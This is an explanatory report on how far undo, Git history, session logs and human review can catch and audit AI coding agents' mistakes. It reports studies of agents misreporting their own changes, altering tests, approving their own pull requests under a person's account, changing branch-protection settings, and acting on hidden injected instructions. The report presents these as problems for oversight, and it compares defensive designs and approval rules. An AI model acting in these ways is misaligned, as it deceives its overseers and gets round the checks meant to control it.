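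*DocOps* (2026), which tested agents on complex document work, found that their most common failing was to accept a result that looked right without checking whether it worked. The agents also damaged formulas and the rules that limit what users can enter in a cell.

### Limits set before the edit

A user can also decide in advance what an edit may change. In *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a list of limits, a second model reviews the list, and an ordinary program enforces it. For a request to change the title of a paper, the limits might allow changes to at most two lines in one file and require that the author's name and two section labels remain. If the edit breaks a limit, the program does not save it.

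The researchers tested this on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting system that uses written formatting commands. They planted a fault in each task, for example in a citation that had to survive. None of the faults got through in 360 runs with limits. When agents edited the text without limits, 132 faults got through in one set of 180 runs and 120 in another.

Chen and colleagues also tried Git's three-way merge, which finished without a conflict in 176 of 180 runs but let through 123 faults. A deleted citation, for example, causes no conflict if nobody else has changed the same lines.

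The researchers chose the faults, so the zero doesn't mean that limits stop every error. A limit on the number of changed lines would have missed the café's wrong amount, because the new dates already changed every line. To catch it, the list would also have to require all the amounts to stay the same.

### What tests miss

Programmers can also catch bad changes with automatic tests, which run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. This may partly explain why Python did so well in DELEGATE-52, since models can learn from many tasks whose results a program can check. But tests detect only the errors that somebody thought to test for.

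Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 code changes by 18 models, all of which had passed their tests. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. About 11% of the blocks made no difference to the test results, but 89% of those the researchers could examine did change what the program does, for example by causing an error on certain inputs. The share of unneeded blocks was slightly higher in human developers' changes, about 14%, so the problem isn't limited to agents.

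The researchers also planted 1,962 small bugs to see which tests would catch them. Agent-written tests caught 68%, and the older tests in the same files caught 46%. Agents were worse at reviewing their own work. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to find unneeded code in their changes, the agents found 36% of it.

Tests are more useful together with checkpoints. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) identified five cases in which an agent wrote a correct fix and later overwrote it while still working on the task. All five fixes passed the full set of tests, so a harness that saved every passing version would have kept them. However, running the tests after every edit could mean 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

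### Finding the bad commit with `git bisect`

When a check fails, the owner knows that the file is wrong but not when it went wrong. If the ledger is in a Git repository and the agent has made a commit after each task, there may be 1,000 commits between the last known good version and the current one. Checking them one by one could take days.

The command `git bisect` finds the first bad commit by binary search. The user names one good commit and one bad one, and Git opens the commit halfway between them. If this version is good, the error came later. If it is bad, the error was already there, so it came in this commit or an earlier one. Either answer rules out about half of the commits, and Git then opens the middle one of those that remain:

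1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

This takes 10 checks. Searching *n* commits takes about log₂ *n* checks, so a million would take only 20. The same method works by hand on any series of dated copies. With 90 nightly backups, the owner would have to open at most seven.

A script can check each version. For the café, it could add up February's payments and compare the sum with the bank statement. The command `git bisect run ./check.sh` runs the script on one version after another until it finds the first bad commit. The script should not be part of the project's history, because Git would replace it with an older version at every step.

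The search depends on a reliable check. One wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the history, and it then ends at an innocent commit. If a check is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

`git bisect` works well when the test is whether a sum matches the bank's figure, but poorly when the test is a model's opinion on whether a text has got worse. The error must also have stayed in the file since it first appeared. If an error appeared in a payment in March, someone corrected it in April, and an agent brought it back in May, the search may find either the March commit or the May one.

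Smaller commits also make the error easier to find. If the agent commits after each task, the search leads to a small set of changes that the owner can read in a minute, but if it commits once a week, the owner still has to find one wrong amount among hundreds.

Reverting the whole commit would also undo the new dates, so the owner may prefer to correct the one line by hand. The commit's date still limits the search for other damage. If the error dates from the morning of 2 March, the owner has to check only the reports produced after that, including the summary for the bank and the tax return.

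## Can people audit what an agent changed?

Suppose `git bisect` leads the café owner to the commit that changed 2,310 euros to 3,210. The owner can now correct the ledger, but to prevent the next error, they also need to know whether an agent or the bookkeeper made the change, who asked for it, and why an amount changed when the task was to reformat dates. An audit has to answer these questions from records, and Git reliably records only what changed.

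### What a commit proves

| Question | What Git stores | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The content of every tracked file before and after | Strong |
| Who changed it, and when? | Names, email addresses and dates | Weak, because they come from the user's settings and the computer's clock |
| On whose instruction? | Nothing, unless the message mentions it | None by default |
| Why? | The commit message | A claim by the person or agent that wrote it |

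Git computes each commit's identifier from its files, names, dates and message, and from the identifier of the commit before it. Changing one character in any of these produces a different identifier, so an auditor who wrote down the identifier can later tell whether the commit is still the same.

The author's name on a Git commit can be wrong. Git copies the name from a setting the user typed in, and an agent on the same computer normally commits under it too. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote a proof that a computer can check. The models' sessions generated all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author, and the rest named only people. Early in the project, agents used the Git credentials already on the developers' computers.

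Commits made by agents are hard to identify afterwards. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits, removed the agent markers and trained detectors to recognise agents' work without them. In the main test, 5.9% of the commits were by agents. Only 33.2% of the commits that the best detector flagged were by agents, and it missed about half of the agents' commits. Some of its false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers counted every commit that had no marker as a person's. The best clue was that agents write longer commit messages, but a long message is poor evidence that an agent made a particular commit. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that tools should record the author when they make the commit.

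A signature is stronger evidence of who made a commit than the name recorded in it. The user's computer signs the commit with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that a person or program with access to the private key signed exactly that commit. If an agent can use its owner's key, its signature looks the same as the owner's. Giving the agent its own key solves that problem, but no signature shows who gave the instruction or whether anyone read the change.

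### The agent's account of its own work

Agents usually describe their changes in the commit message or the pull request. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared these descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests, using a score based on the length of the description, the types of file it mentions and the kind of task. The description matched the code poorly in 1.7% of pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

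The researchers also read 432 descriptions that didn't fully match the agent's changes. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% counts only crude mismatches, and in a hand-labelled sample the score missed 45% of the misleading descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes. But "reformatted all dates" would fit the café's commit without mentioning the wrong amount. A summary helps a reviewer decide where to look first, but the reviewer then has to check it against the diff, the line-by-line list of changes.

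### Why a list of commands is not enough

Most harnesses keep a log of the commands an agent ran, but a line such as `python3 fix_dates.py` doesn't show that the script altered a payment in a ledger. To reconstruct the change, the owner would need the script and the ledger as they were before the script ran. Similarly, a log entry of `rm *.tmp` doesn't name the deleted files, because the shell expanded the pattern when the command ran.

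Comparing the files before and after each command, as YoloFS's journal does, fills this gap. The command log is still worth keeping because it can show which step caused a difference and what the agent tried before that.

### How tidy histories lose evidence

Many projects squash a pull request when they accept it, combining all its commits into one. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) gives the example of a feature that took three weeks, twenty commits and several reviewers. After squashing, the history contains a single change with one author and one date.

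Suppose the café's agent reformatted the dates in its first commit, accidentally deleted the February payments in its second, and re-entered them in its third with two digits swapped. The owner can trace the error through the separate commits. The squashed commit shows only new dates and one wrong amount, so the owner can't tell from it that the agent deleted anything.

Undoing a mistake can destroy the evidence of it. If a repository's owner resets a branch to an earlier commit and force-pushes it, the bad commits disappear from the visible history, and Git eventually deletes them. `git revert` keeps both the error and its correction in the history. If a reset is necessary, running `git branch incident-2-march` first keeps the old commits under that name.

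Automatic checkpoints are a poor substitute for this record because products delete them and they rarely include the reason for a change. *Checkpoints Are Recovery, Not History* (Bob, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an autonomous agent (not IBM's Bob), describes a system with only hidden snapshots as able to undo changes but not remember them.

### Linking a commit to the session behind it

The agent's session log can supply what a commit lacks because it contains the user's instruction, the commands, their results and the agent's stated reasons. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how every commit message from Copilot's cloud agent links to the session log. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and GitHub signs it. Together, these records cover all four questions in the table, though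 the reasons are still the agent's own account.

Auditing agents on a user's own computer requires an extra tool. Cognition (2026) describes Agent Trace, a format that links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them. According to *Lore* (2026), the git-ai project links each AI-written line to the agent, the model and the prompts. *Lore* itself proposes writing the reasons for a change into the commit message in a fixed structure. Entire CLI saves whole sessions on a separate branch of the repository. Traces (2026) attaches a reference to each commit as a Git note, a comment that Git stores outside the commit. Squashing commits creates a new one, so notes on the old commits do not automatically carry over.

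A link from a change to the agent's session log is useful only while the log exists. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers changes at a startup from 21 July onwards, but its session transcripts start on 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. A café owner who finds an error after three months would have no transcript to check.

Keeping complete session logs also carries risks, because they can contain passwords and private remarks and let colleagues see how each person works. Thoughtworks (2026) recommends trying Entire CLI only in collaborative teams with a strong culture of trust. Few projects have a nearly complete record so far. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 repositories with linked sessions, and half of those repositories have eight sessions or fewer.

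Reading the logs can be worth the effort, because an auditor can often find the point where the agent should have noticed the error. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs. They report that 72% of the logs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### An approval with no known decision behind it

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a three-engineer London company that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for an outside audit of how it controls changes. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main branch needed approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass the automatic tests. Apart from routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges in the next two weeks met both conditions.

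In 71 of them, however, the only valid approval came from a Claude Code session that used Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent's marker. An auditor who reads GitHub's record would conclude that one person had checked another's work, when an agent may have both written the change and approved it.

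Even a person's decision can be missing from the record. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Choosing GitHub's "Request changes" option instead would have blocked them.

The paper covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But the same problem can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

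### How closely people review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer's load had doubled.

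| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people can reverse only the mistakes they find, and with less human review they may find fewer. He et al. note that their measures don't capture defects, outages or hard-to-maintain code. No one planted known errors to count how many the reviewers caught.

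Open-source projects leave even more agent work unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. But people seem to review agents' work about as often as they review each other's. In repositories with pull requests from both, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Their comments differed more. A quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work.

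How long a pull request takes to be accepted is a poor measure of attention because it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's in every quarter it studied. At the company in He and colleagues' study, however, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance.

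Changes to tests deserve more attention than they get. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 sampled agent pull requests modified existing tests. Of all the sampled pull requests that changed the tested code, 50.4% changed no tests. Milanese et al. (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, point out that adding a test is fairly self-contained, but a contributor who changes or deletes one has to understand what it checks. A reviewer has to understand this too, because a test changed to accept a wrong result will also hide later errors.

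*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among agents' changes, people skipped review most often for changes to tests. In projects that accept some changes without review, the unreviewed rate was 69% for agents' test changes and 25% for their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

### How much an honest reviewer would have to read

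In a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, the software company SmartBear recommended reading no more than about 300 to 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers found fewer defects. The reviewers were reading code written by people, so the rate for agents' code may differ. The estimates below use 400 lines an hour.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers opened 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, over about 15.2 working days. If everyone reviewed as many as they opened, each developer would review 2.9 per working day. The median pull request had 61 changed lines. At Bashi AI, engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals per day of reviewing. Manji's example of a typical agent-marked pull request had 922 lines.

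| | Company in He and colleagues' study | Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer per day | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Changed lines in a typical one | 61 | 922 |
| Lines to read per day | About 180 | About 6,000 |
| Time at 400 lines an hour | 27 minutes | 15 hours |

A reviewer can manage the first load but not the second, because getting through 6,000 lines in two hours would mean reading 50 lines a minute.

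Both estimates are rough. A few very large pull requests can raise the average far above the median, so 27 minutes is probably too low. Fifteen hours is probably too high, because some approvals at Bashi AI only renewed an earlier one after a routine update, and the 922 lines come from a subset of the changes. Still, one of the engineers told Manji that they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and that review agents read the diff for them. An approval there meant the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.

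### Approval prompts

Permission prompts before each action similarly strain the user's attention. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to figures from Anthropic in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic writes that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. It doesn't show how many harmful requests people approve, which matters more. But many prompts give users little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that products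 shouldn't treat repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from checking each step to watching the run, which works for mistakes they can see at the time, but a swapped digit in a long ledger is easy to miss with either method.

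Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to make most of these decisions. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions go too far. The model would stop about 8 of them, along with about 4 ordinary ones, so the user could look closely at 12 actions instead of skimming 1,000. About 2 of the 10 would still go through.

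### What automated reviewers catch

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions with one planted bug each. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run. When finding the bug required knowledge of the subject, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In all five reviews of one function, the reviewer criticised a harmless assumption about sorting and called the faulty calculation correct. The range was just as wide with four models from three families, so a second AI reviewer may not catch what the first misses. Each experiment used only five functions, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate.

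The café's error is hard to catch for the same reason. Nothing in the ledger shows that 3,210 euros is wrong, so any reviewer would need the supplier's invoice. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times even though the automatic checks had passed.

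Automated reviewers can also damage correct work. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other 5. The request to fix something probably encouraged these changes. When a separate checking program first reported no problems, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. An AI reviewer is therefore safer if it can report problems but not edit the code.

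### Arrangements that make an audit easier

Small commits make changes easier to review and to undo individually. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that one huge commit and a series of small ones can contain identical code but take very different amounts of work to review. Its tests show that agents can draft a usable split of a large change, though they have more trouble with changes from real sessions than with artificial mixtures. If the café's agent had reformatted the dates in a separate commit, any altered amount in that commit would have been an obvious mistake.

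Each agent should also have its own branch and account, which Manji recommends but had not yet tried. On GitHub, a separate account doesn't stop an agent from approving pull requests, because the permission to open one also allows approving one. The project can require approval from a code owner (an account responsible for given files) and list only people as code owners. An agent can then still comment, but its approval doesn't count.

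Protection rules help only on the branches they cover. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before the tests on their final version had started. Those tests later passed, and the combined change went through a proper review before it reached the main branch. Only people should be able to change the rules. Agents at Bashi AI had the same administrator rights as Manji and made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. The project should also block forced pushes to shared branches and keep session logs at least as long as backups.

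Reviewers who don't have time to read everything should check deletions, changes to existing tests, payments and anything that leaves the company before new comments or formatting. Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to a harmful result, for example when an agent copies customer records into a report and later publishes it. For such cases, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that contains the same facts as a chronological log but groups steps by their combined result.

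A reviewer who can't check every change can read a random sample in full. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a strict form of this for AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, they stop developing it until they can.

At Bashi AI's volume, reading one pull request in ten would take each reviewer about an hour and a half a day. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 pull requests, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

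1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A reviewer who checks a random 10% of an agent's changes has a 10% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs only once, so the most consequential changes need a full review every time.

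## Does the ability to undo justify giving an agent more freedom?

Nobody can read everything a busy agent changes, so its user has to decide which actions it may take without asking. Being able to undo an action is a good reason to allow it, but only if someone would notice a mistake in time and the undo would repair most of the damage. Checking whether an undo command exists is much easier than checking whether those two conditions hold.

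### Why undo could replace some approvals

Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. The model lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit and approve the whole plan before anything happens. The user makes one decision instead of dozens about individual commands, but still has to make it before seeing any results.

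Undo lets the user decide whether to keep a change after it has been made. Interface designers favoured this approach long before there were AI agents. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* argues that people act out of habit and will always make some mistakes, so a program should let them undo those mistakes instead of showing warnings. Gmail, for example, deletes a message at once and then offers to restore it. *GOEX* applies similar reasoning to agents. In the YoloFS tests, Claude Code interrupted its user less than half as often when changes were held for a final review.

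Users also seem willing to give an agent more freedom when less is at stake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students gave it wide autonomy for advice and low-stakes tasks, but wanted it to ask before taking irreversible actions that other people would see. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. An undo button does little to address that regret, because the result may be fine.

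### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule compares the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the share of that loss that the user can recover. The agent should ask first when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > cost of asking

As a made-up example, suppose a mistake has a 1% chance of happening and would cause a $500 loss, and interrupting the user takes $1 worth of their time.

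| Share recovered | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.01 × $500 × 0.1 = $0.50 | $1 | Act |
| *r* = 0.4 | 0.01 × $500 × 0.6 = $3.00 | $1 | Ask |

The two options break even at *r* = 0.8.

The share recovered is the hardest of these numbers to know. A company can count its agents' known mistakes and estimate what they cost, but *r* depends on several things that can each go wrong. Suppose a good copy exists 95% of the time, someone notices the mistake before the copy expires 90% of the time, and the restore works without destroying later work 95% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the loss is in the files and the rest is outside them. If these are independent,

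*r* = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

Each of the four figures looks reassuring, but the result is below 0.8, so the agent should ask.

The rule also assumes that asking prevents the mistake. If the user would catch only a quarter of the mistakes in the second row, asking would cost $1 and save only $0.75 on average. Neither acting nor asking is a good choice in that case. It would be better to raise *r*, for example by copying the files first, or to deny the agent that action.

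The rule also handles rare disasters poorly. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500,000 has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the rule lets the agent act even if nothing could be recovered. A small firm that couldn't survive such a loss may reasonably want the agent to ask anyway.

### Judging the result instead of the command

The argument for undo assumes that people who look at the result will see what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that passed the checks.

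Participants readily recognised faulty code when it failed visibly. They often missed silent defects, and often with high confidence. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, while others misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews for the same study, one user said they did not look at much of what the agent does "unless it is not working".

The study didn't involve undo, but it suggests that *r* may be low for mistakes that look fine, since people don't restore files they are happy with. Reading the agent's steps isn't a dependable alternative. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who reviewed a detailed record of an agent's actions missed small errors with a large impact (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Reviewing results may still be easier than approving commands, but it requires checks that can expose a silent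 error, such as comparing the ledger's total with the bank statement.

### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

A harness could ask the user only about actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that works this way on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of these, an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary runs.

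The researchers counted the points in the recorded actions where each policy would have paused to ask, without running the agents again. A read/write rule separates actions that change something from those that only read. The guard asks about every action in classes R2 to R4, which range from actions that need compensation to actions that nobody can undo. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard also treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

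An attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could tell which action was responsible.

| Policy | Attack actions it would have paused | Requests for approval in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility guard with saved copies | 29 of 29 | 1,903 |

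The guard would have paused every attack action in this sample, 11 more than the simple rule. Those 11 catches depend on counting a web page fetch as a possible leak. Waghmare and Sufi count it that way because the request itself can carry data to whoever runs the site. When they counted it as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simple rule. All 11 cases also come from one simulated environment, a company's Slack workspace. A pause stops an attack only if the user then rejects the action.

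The guard would not have saved the user any work compared with the read/write rule, since both would have asked an average of about 1.6 questions per ordinary run. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

Saved copies removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs, even though this policy requires no approval for an action that the user can undo exactly. This is probably because of the kind of work the agents were doing. In 1,819 of the 1,904 cases, the guard would have interrupted an agent doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a copy of a private file can't undo a change to a customer's booking. The researchers tested saved copies on only 59 additions to files. Just 15 of those met their conditions, and 14 of the 15 were in runs under attack.

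The replay is therefore good evidence that undo saves few questions in customer service, but weak evidence about an agent that edits code all day. Most of that agent's changes are to files, and the YoloFS figures suggest that undo can save many questions in such work.

### When the labels disagree

A harness has to know which actions are reversible before it can give an agent more freedom to take them. Developers of MCP tools can attach hints indicating, for example, that a tool only reads data, may destroy something, or deals with outside systems. The MCP specification warns against trusting these hints unless they come from a trusted source.

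Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared the results with their draft ratings. The hints and ratings differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the hints stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. A harness that followed the hints would have let the agent act without approval for 20 tools where the rating called for it, and would have asked for approval for 41 where the rating did not.

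Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable. For all 13 tools that the researchers had rated as compensable and could compare, the rating therefore differed from the hints.

Some of the 118 differences may come from wrong ratings rather than wrong hints. The researchers drafted the ratings with AI assistance, and in Sufi's later review, only 75 of 148 stayed in the same class and 67 moved to a higher one. The review also had mistakes. The AI suggested that a tool for searching a web page had no effects, missing an option that makes the tool write to a file. No independent reviewer has rated the same tools, so nobody knows how often two careful people would agree.

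A label is a convenient substitute for an estimate of *r*, but neither the developers' hints nor these ratings are reliable enough to be the only reason for letting an agent act. Testing a restore on the actual files or database takes longer but gives much better evidence.

### Harm that comes before the restore

Some harm happens before anyone can undo the agent's changes. PocketOS's customers, for example, had a weekend of disruption before the database was restored. In the decision rule, this harm lowers *r* even when all the data is restored.

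How soon an edit starts to cause harm can matter more than whether it can be undone. If an agent puts a wrong price in a draft that nobody will read until Monday, the owner has the weekend to find it. The same edit on a live website can cost money within a minute, even though it is just as easy to undo.

### Does an undo button make people less careful?

*Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) argues that undo can encourage riskier behaviour. People who are used to undo try things they would otherwise avoid, and so make more mistakes. If undo then fails in a few cases, some people suffer losses they would have avoided if they had never had undo, because they would have been more careful.

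In Microsoft Word 5.1, a user could normally undo an accidental deletion, but not after switching to or from the outline view. Word 6 fixed this and allowed up to 100 steps of undo, which created a new risk. A user who undid too many steps could redo them, but a single accidental key press before doing so discarded them for good. Replit's checkpoints have a similar limit, since a user who rolls back can't roll forward again after making new changes.

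Dix and colleagues did not test their argument in an experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it with AI agents. The closest experiments are in virtual reality, where people undid their own movements or building steps.

In *UndoPort*, Müller, Ye and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people to collect coins in a virtual maze. Some versions of the task had a button that took them back to their previous position. Participants re-entered corridors an average of 0.5 times per coin with the button and 0.4 times without it. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants paid less attention to avoiding errors when they had the button. Disorientation is at least as plausible, because the difference appeared only when the screen went black during each jump (0.6 with the button, 0.3 without). When participants could see themselves moving, the rate was 0.4 with or without the button.

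In *Just Undo It* (2024), 32 people worked in pairs to build towers from virtual blocks. One participant wrote that being able to undo their own moves gave them "confidence to take risks". Without undo, participants worried about mistakes and said they acted more thoughtfully. Undo didn't reliably make the towers taller, but it reduced the number of times people picked up a block.

These studies are weak evidence about agents. The participants made the mistakes themselves and could often see the result straight away, as when a tower fell over. An agent's user has to find the agent's mistake, possibly weeks later. For a direct test, researchers could show two groups an agent's work with the same planted errors, give only one group an undo button, and count how many errors each group caught.

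Even if undo does make people careless, it can still be worth having. If mistakes become *k* times as common, undo increases the total loss only when

*k* × (1 − *r*) > 1

With *r* = 0.9, mistakes would have to become more than ten times as common to outweigh the benefit of undo, but with *r* = 0.4, an increase of about 67% would be enough. Mistakes rose by 25% in the maze experiment, which is too small an increase in either case, though there is no reason to expect the same figure with agents. Carelessness could also lower *r*, since people who check less notice fewer of the mistakes they could have undone. The danger is therefore greatest when users wrongly believe that undo is reliable.

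### How current rules treat reversible actions

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent may make restorable changes on its own if it notifies the user afterwards. For a compensable action, it should ask first or stay within a budget the user has already approved. It should always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and should never take an irreversible one autonomously. They also warn that having an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy. A deployment must also meet conditions much like those for exact restoration, have a tested way of restoring the earlier state, and protect later work.

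Undo has a different role in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which proposes a design for agents that an attacker may already control. A separate program, which the agent cannot alter, checks every action before executing it. The last of the design's four principles, reversible execution, is to save enough of the earlier state before a destructive action to be able to undo it. Fokou's implementation copies a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it. By default it keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, in a place the agent cannot change.

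In this design, the agent gets no extra freedom because of undo. Undo is for harmful actions that get past the checks, and Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. The principle that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible is too strong, because the copies expire and mistakes can stay hidden for longer than 30 days. In Fokou's tests, the default checks blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions, but the tests did not measure how well the system restores files.

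Claude Code's instructions give its model more freedom when an action is reversible. *Executing Actions with Care*, a page on a website independent of Anthropic, reproduces a version of these instructions, though the current ones may differ. In this version, the model can generally take "local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests" without asking. It should check with the user before deleting files, overwriting uncommitted changes, running `git reset --hard`, pushing code or sending messages.

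The instructions give much the same reason as the decision rule, which is that a pause does little harm and an unwanted action can do a lot. They also tell the model that approval for one push does not cover later ones. But if a user asks the agent to work more independently, it may skip the confirmation. Claude Code's ability to rewind a file edit also depends on whether the model made it with the Edit tool or through the shell.

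The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring and policing. An ordinary coding agent does not fall into this category just because it edits files. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

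Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a checkpoint or an exact restore, and it does not define what it means to reverse an output. An employer might reverse an automatic rejection by inviting the applicant to an interview, but another candidate may already have the job. The article also does not allow less oversight for systems with better undo. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

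| Rule | What the agent may do without asking | When a person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi's policy | Restorable changes, with a notice afterwards | Compensable actions outside a budget, and anything harder to undo |
| Fokou's design | Actions that pass the checks | Irreversible external actions, and cases the checks can't settle |
| Claude Code's instructions | Local, reversible actions | Destructive, hard-to-reverse or shared actions, unless the user has allowed them |
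| Article 14 | Not specified | Before acting on a biometric match, with exceptions |

These parts of the AI Act do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
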